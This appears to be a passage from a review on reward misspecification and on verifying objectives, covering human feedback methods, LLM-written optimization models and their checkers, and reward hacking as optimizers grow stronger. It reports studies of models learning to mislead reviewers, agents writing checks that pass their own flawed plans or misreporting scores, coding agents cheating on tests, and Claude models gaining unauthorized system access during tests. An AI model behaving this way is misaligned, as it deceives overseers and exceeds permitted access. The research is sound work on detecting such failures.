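In another version, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and collected almost no apples. ReQueST produced the only agent that could do the task, because that agent's reward came from the contractor's scores instead of the blocks.

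The study shows that people can provide enough data for the method to work in a fairly complex world. It is weaker evidence that people would notice a harm nobody had mentioned, because the researchers told the contractors how to score the clips, with higher scores for being closer to an apple and negative scores near the edge or the blocks.

These instructions had their own mistake. An agent that maximized its closeness to an apple would walk up to one and stay there without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues realized this by considering the optimal policy, and added a bonus for eating an apple. A contractor who followed the original instructions perfectly would have reproduced the mistake, so considering the optimal policy was useful even though a person judged every clip.

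### Treating the written reward as a clue

People can't review every situation in advance, so an agent also needs a sensible way to act in situations its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The written reward presumably led to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. The agent therefore considers which other rewards would make that behaviour good, and acts cautiously where those rewards differ.

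Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain that a robot crosses. The probability that w is the set of weights the designer really wants is:

P(w | written reward, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot assigned to w before it saw the written reward. The features φ describe what the robot would do in the training environment if it followed the written reward, and w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were right. β is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so it accounts for how much better or worse the designer could have done.

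Suppose a robot in training can reach its target over four squares of dirt or two squares of grass. The written reward subtracts 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route, which loses 4 points instead of 6. The training map has no lava, and the designer left the penalty for lava at zero.

For simplicity, suppose β is 1 and the designer could have written only two rewards, one leading to each route. If the true penalty for grass is 3 points, the chance that the designer would write this reward is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 88%. If the true penalty is 1 point, the grass route loses only 2 points, and the chance falls to e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or about 12%. The written reward is good evidence that the true penalty for grass is high. But neither route crosses lava, so these chances are the same whatever the true penalty for lava is, and the robot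 can't learn anything about that penalty from the zero the designer wrote for it.

Now the robot arrives at a new map, where it can cross one square of lava and one of dirt, or go around over four squares of dirt. If it takes the written reward literally, it crosses the lava, because that route loses 1 point and the detour loses 4. If the robot allows for a lava penalty of either 0 or 10 points, the lava route could lose as many as 11, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. A robot that plans for the average may still cross the lava. If it gives the higher penalty only a 20% chance, the lava route loses 3 points on average, which is still less than 4.

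Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, but the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and relied on 50 noisy measurements of each square. The method did much worse when the designer had written the reward using a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

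A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. If an unfamiliar square might add 20 points or subtract 10, a robot that plans for the worst case will stay away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about such cases. An imagined trip across the lava would be a good example to show the designer, because the candidate rewards give it very different scores.

Inverse reward design helps with things the designer never considered, but it doesn't correct the designer's mistakes about things they did consider. Anca Dragan, who helped develop both methods, said in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, that keeping an agent uncertain about its reward doesn't solve the problem of systematically biased feedback. In one of her examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking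 system and replaces another customer's name, and the user sees a reservation and gives it a thumbs up.

### When a system learns to win approval

People may become worse at judging a system as training makes it better at pleasing them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on language models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers scored the answers to questions with two reward models learned from human judgments. For the programs, they approximated human judgment by rewarding any program that passed two very simple tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

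They then asked 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in programming, to judge the models' work. Reviewers had 3 minutes for an answer or 10 minutes for a program, and earned more for correct judgments. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the work. Reviewers also approved a larger share of the wrong outputs:

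| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If half of all answers are correct and reviewers approve 80% of the correct ones, training with the general reward would lower the chance that an approved answer is correct from 63% to 53%, only slightly above the 50% for all answers.

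Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so laziness doesn't explain the change. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and making consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed all the reviewers' tests even when it was wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded models for correct work, reviewers were fooled far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

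The models were small by current standards, and reviewers with more time might do better. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use approval both to train a system and to check it. New reviewers may not solve it, since none of the reviewers in this experiment had trained the models.

### How well do people review plans?

An agent that proposes a plan before acting gives its user a chance to object. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 people used that chance. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old language model, and proposed plans for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill. Three of the plans were flawed.

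The plan for one task put two currency transactions into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, so it would miss one of the transactions. When people could not edit the plan, it failed every time, yet 80–89% of them trusted it to produce the right outcome.

Some people who trusted a flawed plan were right about the outcome. The plan for the credit card payment also fell short of the researchers' standard, but the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time when working alone. The currency task is therefore clearer evidence that people miss serious mistakes.

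Letting people edit the plans helped a little with the currency task, where the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also made correct plans worse. The agent succeeded at setting the alarm 95% of the time by itself and only 75% of the time when people could edit the plan first. A review process that lets people change a plan therefore needs to include a check of their changes.

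Asking reviewers to think harder may not help much. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, either a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. A second had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, rather like an informal sensitivity analysis. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

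People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed plans least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no extra question. Another analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions question to less accurate reviews than no extra question. These conflicting results are a poor basis for choosing either question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so their opinion of a review method seems to be a bad guide to whether it works.

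People are much better at noticing obvious problems than hidden ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it passed the checks but had a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

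This is about finished code, but the lesson probably applies to plans too. A plan that calls for 500 gallons of vinegar is like a visible failure, while a plausible plan that omits something important is like a silent defect.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers set limits before an agent starts, plan with it, watch it work and check the finished result. But they find its code hard to review, and some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows that this is risky when a system's training rewards passing simple tests.

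### Long plans and expert tasks

Rahtz and colleagues had people score 700 clips, each showing less than a second of behaviour. They spent 10 hours scoring less than ten minutes of behaviour in total. At this rate, scoring a robot's eight-hour shift would take about 500 hours, so a reviewer can see only a small selection of what a robot might do. It is therefore important to choose the most revealing clips, as ReQueST tries to do.

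Short clips can also hide mistakes that build up over time. The delivery robot that steps back and forth through a gate looks as if it is making progress whenever it steps through in the right direction. A reviewer who saw only that step might well label it good and recreate the faulty reward. Only a longer clip would show that the robot never delivers the parcel.

Some tasks are hard to judge even when a reviewer sees everything. Reddy and colleagues cite managing a public transit system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments as examples. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods in which AI systems help people evaluate complex behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognize, and call for more research on AI-assisted evaluation.

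Experts may not be much more reliable as reviewers if training has already removed the mistakes they would notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues this about AI systems that do AI safety research. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones reviewers miss. Reviewers may also have to check large amounts of AI-generated work quickly, which would make them miss more.

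### When reviewers disagree

Even experienced reviewers disagree about questions with a right answer. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between reviewers' judgments was 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement. People are likely to disagree more about what they want, as Boston's families did. ReQueST avoids this problem by assuming a single user, and in the study with human raters, one contractor did all the scoring in each round.

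If several real reviewers labelled the same action differently, the fixed reward for each label would determine how their disagreement was resolved. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues gave a good step 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. Suppose some reviewers call an action good, the rest call it unsafe, and the reward model learns the share of each label. The action then scores above zero only if fewer than about 9% of reviewers call it unsafe. In the car-racing game, where a good step earned 10 points and an unsafe one −1, the action scores above zero if fewer than about 91% call it unsafe. The researchers chose these rewards to make the agents suitably careful or bold.

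ReQueST might not reveal such a dispute, because it finds uncertain cases by searching for trajectories on which its neural networks' predictions differ. If every network learns that half the reviewers call an action unsafe, the predictions match and the search won't flag the case. Designers therefore need to keep each reviewer's labels separate and, as with the delivery plan, record the reasons. The reasons can show whether reviewers disagree about what the robot will do, which a longer clip may settle, or about whether that behaviour is acceptable, which more labels won't settle.

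## What changes when a language model writes the objective?

When a language model turns a written request into an optimization model, the person who made the request may never read the objective. The objective can be wrong because the request left out something the person wants or because the objective doesn't match the request.

### From a request to a program

In *MiniOpt*, Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026) train small language models to formulate and solve optimization problems in two stages. The model first describes the problem in five parts: sets, parameters, variables, an objective and constraints. It then writes a Python program that states the problem, calls a solver and prints the answer.

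Suppose the delivery firm's manager gives a language model a written description of the parcel problem, with the usual 100 driver-hours and a minimum of 10 rural parcels. The model's program should include the constraint r ≥ 10, which gives a plan of 60 town parcels and 10 rural ones. If the model writes r ≤ 10 by mistake, the solver still reports an optimum of 100 town parcels and no rural ones. A manager who saw only the totals would prefer the faulty program, because its plan delivers 100 parcels rather than 70.

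Error messages don't reveal this kind of mistake. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that only 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors, which solver messages can help fix. In one test on problems that combined several parts, a language model's programs produced feasible solutions 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% of the programs stated the problem correctly.

The numbers can also be wrong. When Zhao and colleagues moved the data for some problems into separate files, language models often wrote code to load the files but then put invented numbers into the optimization model.

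Researchers have often judged such programs by comparing the best objective value with a known answer. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) explains why this is unreliable. A correct model that states profits in another currency gives a different value, while a faulty model can give the right value by luck. For example, a program that leaves out the limit of 200 waiting town parcels gives the right answer for 100 driver-hours and the wrong one for 300.

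### How often do agents get it right?

In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 14 combinations of language model and agent software on 107 tasks, such as scheduling surgery and planning production. Each agent gets a written brief and data files, and has 45 minutes to write a program, which then has 5 minutes to find a plan. A hidden program checks whether the plan breaks any rules and scores its quality. To pass, a plan must break no rules and score above 0.4, on a scale where matching the reference solution scores at least 0.5.

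The best combination, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Codex software, passed 35.5% of all tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reached 43.0% in *VERAS* with the same language model by adding further checks and repairs, but they had studied results on these tasks while developing their system. Newer language models may do considerably better.

Li and colleagues trace 54.8% of the failed attempts to modelling errors, such as missing a rule or encoding it wrongly. In one easy task, a manufacturer had to produce at least a minimum share of every order. GPT-5.4 wrote a model that could reject orders, and its plan produced nothing for three of the 20 orders. The checker it wrote also allowed rejected orders, so the plan passed. The reported profit was about 12,306, compared with 11,688 for a valid plan from another agent. Anyone who read the plan could have noticed that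 three orders had no production and asked why.

Other faults were harder to see. One agent scheduled two operations for the same minute in different rooms, although both needed the hospital's only robotic scope. Its checker tested each room separately, so it missed the conflict. Another agent reported 516 passed checks on a plan that broke a daily limit on chicken production.

### The 30-minute bicycle trip

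An agent running on Qwen3.6 Plus misread the travel-time penalty in a task about cycling. A city had to choose among 45 projects to give people the best access to jobs and services. The value of a trip was supposed to decline slowly over the first 20 minutes and faster after that. The agent applied no penalty for the first 20 minutes and the slow decline afterwards, so it gave a 30-minute trip a value of 0.85 instead of 0.35.

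These two figures imply the following values, if a trip that takes no time counts as 1:

| Length of trip | Correct value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 20 minutes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 30 minutes | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Shortening a trip from 20 minutes to 10 should add 0.15, but the agent's score added nothing. Shortening a trip from 30 minutes to 20 should add 0.35, but the agent's score added only 0.15. The agent therefore undervalued projects that made these trips faster.

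The agent searched by swapping projects and keeping the swaps that raised its score. It then used the same scoring routine to check the final plan, so the check could not reveal the mistake. The agent reported a score of about 300.7 million, but the hidden program calculated 204.9 million. The plan broke no rules but failed on quality, because the calculated score was about 5% below the reference solution's 216.5 million.

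Looking at the plan might not have helped, because a list of permitted projects that is 5% worse than the best one can easily look sensible. Working out the value of a single 30-minute trip by hand, directly from the brief, would have exposed the mistake. This is similar to testing a driving reward by comparing a crash with a parked car.

An agent running on Kimi K2.6 matched the reference solution on the same task. It began with a limited list of routes, which made the problem small enough to solve. It then recalculated the shortest routes through the whole network, added useful routes that the list had missed, and solved the problem again. Finally, it tried swapping one project at a time and evaluated each swap with the full objective. It accepted a gain only after confirming it with a calculation that didn't rely on the shortcuts used in the search.

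However, that check was only partly independent, because the same agent had read the brief for both calculations. If it had misread the penalty, the recalculated scores would have been wrong too. Recalculating the routes protects against a poor approximation, but a second reading of the brief is needed to catch a misreading.

### A second reader

Ma and colleagues use the term "correlated specification errors" for mistakes that a program shares with its own checks. In their system, VERAS, a second agent receives the task and the proposed plan, but not the first agent's working history, and looks for rules that the plan breaks. On six hard tasks, VERAS passed five with this second agent and none without it. Ma and colleagues say that six tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. They also warn that withholding the history doesn't remove biases that come from the language model itself.

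Shared biases make a check less effective. Suppose an agent misreads one request in five. If it also writes the check from its own misreading, the check misses all of these mistakes. If a second reader writes the check and errs equally often but independently, both misread at most about one request in 25. But if half of the first agent's misreadings come from wording that would mislead any reader, the check still misses the mistake in at least one request in ten.

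A check should therefore come from a different source than the objective, such as another person or a different language model reading the original request. Adding more checks from the same source helps much less. The 516 checks on the chicken plan could not detect a limit the agent had left out of both its model and its checker.

### Comparing the request with the formulas

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, divide the work of checking among several agents. Their system, OptArgus, compares three things: the request, the mathematical formulas and the code. Experts in operations research drew up a list of 83 types of error for it to look for:

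- 18 concern the objective, such as maximizing a cost.
- 18 concern the variables, such as allowing fractions of something that comes in whole units.
- 31 concern the constraints, such as writing "at most two" for "exactly two".
- 16 concern the code, such as leaving out a constraint that appears in the formulas.

Each of four specialists covers one group of errors, and a coordinating agent decides which of them should examine a case. The agent can ask a second specialist to review a finding that depends on another part of the model. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and writes a report, or reports nothing if there are none.

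The researchers tested the check on 484 models that experts had certified as correct, 1,266 with one planted error each, and 6,292 that 13 language models had written for the same 484 problems. Experts labelled the errors in the last group. For comparison, the researchers also had a single agent do the whole check in one step.

| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct models with at least one false alarm | 51.7% | 14.7% |
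| Planted errors whose group it named first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors whose exact type it named first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 score for detecting faulty models in the last group | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The F1 score combines the share of faulty models a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A system that scored 62% on both would have about the same F1 score as OptArgus. The drop in false alarms is the most useful improvement, because people soon ignore a checker that flags half of all correct models.

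Only 92 of the 6,292 models had an error in the objective, compared with 1,126 that had an error in the variables. This doesn't show that objectives are usually right in practice, because a textbook problem normally states what to maximize, whereas a manager may not have decided that yet.

### Testing by changing the model or its data

Zadorojniy and colleagues at IBM Research instead run the model and test its answers. Their system uses four agents:

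1. The first reads the request and defines a format for solutions, so that the same tests can work on different models.
2. The second writes tests from the request, without seeing the optimization model.
3. The third writes a model, and the system runs the tests on it. If the model fails, the system generates new tests and a new model.
4. The fourth deliberately alters the model, for example by changing a limit from 8 to 7. Good tests should reject the altered version.

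Software engineers call the last step mutation testing. On about 100 textbook problems, the tests rejected 76% of altered models when one language model, o1-preview, ran all four agents, and 69% when a weaker language model wrote the optimization models. Among nine optimization models from outside that run, the tests rejected both of the faulty ones, but also two of the seven correct ones.

These figures are weak evidence about wrong objectives, because the alterations changed constraints. The third agent also sees the tests before it writes its model, so a model that passes them may contain the same misreading as the tests.

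*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) turns sensitivity analysis into a set of tests. Each number in a request has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, which determines how a correct model must respond when that number changes. For example, adding driver-hours can never lower the best total, and increasing the rural requirement can never raise it.

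Some of their tests resemble Sargent's extreme-condition tests. If someone raises the rural requirement to 1,000 parcels, 100 hours can't be enough, so a correct model has no feasible plan. The program that confused "at least" with "at most" would still return 100 town parcels, which proves it wrong. Li and Hai run this test only when they have a reference formulation to confirm that no plan should exist.

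They planted errors in 326 correct models and recorded how many their tests caught:

| Planted error | Caught with a reference formulation | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing instead of maximizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Missing term in the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |

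Without a reference, the tests rely on the structure of the model itself, so a missing constraint leaves nothing for them to contradict.

The tests rejected none of the 326 correct models. An earlier method called ReLoop changes an input drastically and flags a possible missing constraint if the best value barely moves. Li and Hai's version rejected 54.9% of the correct models, because the best value also stays the same when a constraint is present but not binding. ReLoop also seems poor at finding wrong objectives. *ORSMT* (2026), which proposes a different way of verifying such models, reports that ReLoop passed 200 of 202 outputs whose objectives expressed the wrong preferences.

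Li and Hai's false-alarm rate of zero holds only if someone has identified the role of each number correctly. When a language model identified the roles, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated models whose answers were right. A review found real faults in about 23% of the flagged models, and most of the other flags came from misread roles.

Asking a language model for its opinion caught more errors than Li and Hai's tests did, but raised more false alarms. On a smaller set, a majority vote over five answers from one language model caught 93.2% of planted errors and rejected 11.7% of correct models. The tests caught 47.7% and rejected none. Li and Hai suggest using both but treating only a failed test as proof of a fault.

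### Who looks at the optimal plan?

*OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) comes closest to inspecting an optimum for absurdities. It studies programs that a language model writes to represent one company in a supply chain. Each program negotiates orders with a trusted program, and OptiLoop examines the plans that the model-written program proposes during a short trial.

One check looks for a "degenerate plan", here meaning one that orders nothing or almost nothing when the task calls for orders. Another tests whether a program wrongly orders less when the other side offers an incentive to order more. On 40 test problems, the share of programs with the right objective rose from 66% with basic checks to 80% when OptiLoop added these checks and repaired the faults it found.

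Reading code and observing behaviour caught different faults. Of 13 problems that the basic checks had left unsolved, OptiLoop fixed four when given evidence from the code alone, five when given evidence from behaviour alone, and eight when given both. *VeriSimpl* (2026) also combines solving with reading, using the solver's optimum to write simpler questions for a language model to answer.

The main methods differ in whether they solve the model and what they examine:

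| Method | Solves the model? | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| OptArgus | No | Whether the request, formulas and code agree |
| Zadorojniy and colleagues | Yes | Whether solutions pass tests written from the request |
| Li and Hai | Yes, with changed data | Mainly how the best value responds |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, during a negotiation | Proposed plans, their response to incentives, and the code |
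| Ma and colleagues | Yes | Whether the plan follows the rules in the task |

### When the request leaves something out

Suppose the manager forgets to ask for any rural deliveries. The optimal plan from a correct translation of the request then has 100 town parcels and no rural ones. OptArgus would have no mismatch to report, since the formulas match the request. Tests written from the request would not require rural deliveries, and the best total would change correctly when any number was changed. A second agent looking for broken rules would find none.

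OptiLoop's check for nearly empty plans might raise a warning if the model listed each area separately. With one town and nine rural districts, 90% of the quantities would be zero, and OptiLoop warns at 80%. But optimal plans often contain many zeros for good reasons, so someone would still have to decide whether these zeros matter.

A language model may be able to fill in some of what a request omits, because it has general knowledge about the world. In Li and Hai's experiment, most of the language models' false alarms were objections that a formulation allowed fractions where the reference didn't require whole numbers. That objection could be sensible if the quantities were trucks, but an evaluation that treats the written problem as complete would still count it as an error.

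ORAgentBench can't show how well agents handle omissions, because each task contains all the information needed to solve it. *OR-License* (2026) tests this more directly by requiring agents to obtain facts that only the client knows. Xu and colleagues found that some of their remaining failures came from ambiguous requests, and they suggest that future systems ask for clarification.

An agent could use the optimal plan to ask a specific question. A manager asked what the request left out may not know how to answer, but can easily say whether delivering no rural parcels is acceptable. None of the five methods in the table involves showing the plan to the person who made the request.

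## Does an objective that passed stay safe under a stronger optimizer?

An objective that passes a check can still cause trouble later if a more capable system pursues it. There is some reason not to worry, because when new optimization methods produced absurd answers in the past, people usually noticed.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post by Grue_Slinky on the discussion site LessWrong, responds to an essay's prediction that AI will push easily measured goals well past the point where they match what people want. Grue_Slinky argues that people try each new method on everything, quickly notice where it fails, and rarely do large-scale harm along the way. The main example is Dantzig's diet. Grue_Slinky doesn't call the argument decisive, but thinks anyone who disagrees should explain why modern AI differs from linear programming.

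### Why the diet did no harm

Dantzig's diet was a readable list, the vinegar was an obvious mistake, and his wife heard about the diet before anyone ate from it. A commenter on the post pointed out that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people could ignore, whereas a system that acts by itself can do something unexpected before anyone notices.

A trained agent's policy is also much harder to read than a menu, because it usually consists of millions or billions of numbers. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tried to make it readable. They had a second model repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions to earn more reward, leaving its internal numbers unchanged. In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with delusions, but only when the user trusted AI uncritically. The rewritten instructions described this strategy plainly,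 whereas models that learned it through reinforcement learning rarely mentioned it in their written reasoning. When the researchers had another model delete the offending instructions, reward hacking fell and the true reward rose.

This is a promising way to find loopholes in a reward. However, Biddulph and Carroll chose cheats that need no written reasoning, because they expected instructions to have the greatest advantage there. An agent may also learn skills that nobody could put into a page of instructions.

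People can't always examine a system before it acts, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Someone had misconfigured a test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. The tests were meant to show what the models could do before release, but the models did harm during the tests. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It suspects that flawed training environments that rewarded cheating were partly responsible.

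### Faults that appear only in larger models

The faults may also be less obvious than the vinegar. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They scored each agent on both the flawed reward and the one they treated as true. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the accuracy of its observations.

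| Task | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
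| Covid | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Atari | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the average-speed task, small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. For example, suppose nine cars are travelling at 100 km/h and a tenth is waiting to merge. If merging slows all ten cars to 85 km/h, the average is 85 km/h. If the tenth car stays on the ramp forever, the average is 90 km/h. Someone who saw only the average would think the larger network was better.

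The larger network's Covid policy could have looked wise, because it imposed restrictions early and so kept both the number of patients in intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. The problem was that people might not accept strict rules when they could see few signs of illness.

The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so a designer who checked only for this correlation would have approved most of the flawed rewards. A reward approved after testing one kind of capability may also fail under another. Pan and colleagues list the Atari reward that underweights smooth movement as harmless, but report that long training on a reward of this kind first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

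These results show that a fault can appear suddenly as an agent improves, but not how often this happens, because the researchers wrote the flawed rewards themselves. More capable agents did no harm under four of the nine flawed rewards.

### Why a weak optimizer can miss the fault

A check that uses a weak optimizer only shows what a weak optimizer would do. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a loophole and scores higher than any plan that doesn't. A search that tries 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that exploits the loophole, while a search that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one.

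The delivery robot shows how the result can flip without warning. Take the version of its task in which opening the gate for the first time costs 5 points and the discount factor is 0.99. Suppose the robot considers every plan up to a certain number of steps long and follows the best one:

| Plan | Steps needed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 1 | 10.0 |
| One trip through the gate, then deliver | 3 | 5.8 |
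| Six trips, then deliver | 13 | 9.6 |
| Seven trips, then deliver | 15 | 10.3 |

A robot that looks up to 14 steps ahead delivers its parcel at once, but one that looks 15 steps ahead opens the gate first. By then it has already lost the 5 points, so every further trip before delivery looks worthwhile. If it replans after every step, it never delivers the parcel.

Someone who watched only the robot's behaviour would see no change between 1 step and 14. Checking the runner-up plan would give them some warning, because the score of the best plan with a detour rises from 5.8 points to 9.6 over that range. This is another reason to look at near-optimal plans, since one that narrowly misses being chosen now may be chosen when the optimizer improves.

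*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) calls the policies people want "metastable", meaning they are stable only until something pushes the system towards a deeper optimum, the reward hack. Weak training may produce the wanted policy only because it doesn't search far enough to find the hack.

There is some evidence of this in language models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against an AI judge with planted biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. In most settings, the unbiased score eventually fell or levelled off while the biased score kept rising. Two settings produced no hacking. The researchers suspect that the behaviour the judge favoured was rare in those settings, so the model might need much more training to discover it. If so, a designer who evaluated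 those two rewards using the same training runs would have wrongly approved them.

When analysts can solve a task exactly, no stronger optimizer can find a better policy for the same model, but a stronger agent may still find something that the model leaves out. For example, some of Pan and colleagues' Atari agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model of the world exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many possible policies.

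### Do more capable models cheat more?

Recent studies comparing language models do not show that stronger ones cheat more. In *SpecBench* (2026), nearly all coding agents did well on tests they could see, but their results differed on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, and a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. All three commercial coding agents it examined cheated far more on ambiguous problems, but there were only 9 of these, compared with 145 clear ones.

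Studies that follow a model through training are less reassuring. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured cheating on a separate coding benchmark before and after training in an environment with a loophole. One model's cheating rate rose from 4% to 41%. Another's rose from 3% after learning from examples to 17% after reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites cheating rates of 0.6% for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model with more reinforcement learning.

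These findings can both be true. A model that can solve a problem honestly has less need to cheat, while training on a flawed reward strengthens any cheating that increases the reward. "Stronger" can mean better at the task or more heavily optimized for the reward, and heavier optimization seems more dangerous when the objective is flawed.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that cheating rates depend on the task and the software around the model, and does not infer a general effect of scale from them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) raises the question of whether reinforcement learning causes more cheating or merely accompanies other changes, such as greater capability. A comparison between two related models can't fully settle that question.

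### Can anyone predict the turning point?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimization becomes harmful. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their argument starts from the error, meaning the gap between a system's score and its true value. Drawing on earlier mathematical work, they say the outcome depends mainly on whether the true value or the error has the thicker tail, meaning it produces extreme values more often. Optimization remains useful if very good results are more common than very large errors, but it can become useless and then harmful if very large errors are more common. People can't write down the true goal completely, so they can't measure how often extreme errors occur.

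A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose most plans have a score and a true value of zero. One plan in 1,000 is really worth 10 points, and one in a million is worth 20. Independently, one plan in 1,000 has its score inflated by 10 points. Among plans that score 10, half deserve it, so their average true value is 5. What happens among plans that score 20 depends on how rare an error of 20 points is:

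| Share of plans with an error of 20 points | Average true value of plans that score 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a billion | 15 |

Stronger optimization is nearly worthless in the first case and very valuable in the second. A designer who had looked at only a few thousand plans probably couldn't tell which case applied.

Maier and colleagues are right about faults that nobody has thought of, but people can measure one particular failure without writing down everything they want. Luo and colleagues did this for robots that act on the wrong object, and mostly made their predictions before training. In a more restricted version of their experiments, the predicted changes in this failure closely tracked the measured ones across 26 settings (rank correlation 0.89). The method also predicted the fall in success under strong optimization.

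However, those size predictions used the reward increase that each training run had reached, which someone planning a run wouldn't know. Luo and colleagues also note that full training creates new behaviour, so a rule based on the robot's original behaviour can only be approximate.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, come closer to predicting the turning point itself. They trained language models on coding problems with known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. Their simulator works as follows:

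1. For each problem, estimate how often the untrained model solves it, cheats or does something else.
2. Draw a batch of imaginary attempts from these probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities for all the problems, using effects learned from earlier training runs. Rewarding a cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to simulate a whole training run, and simulate many runs to get a range of onset times.

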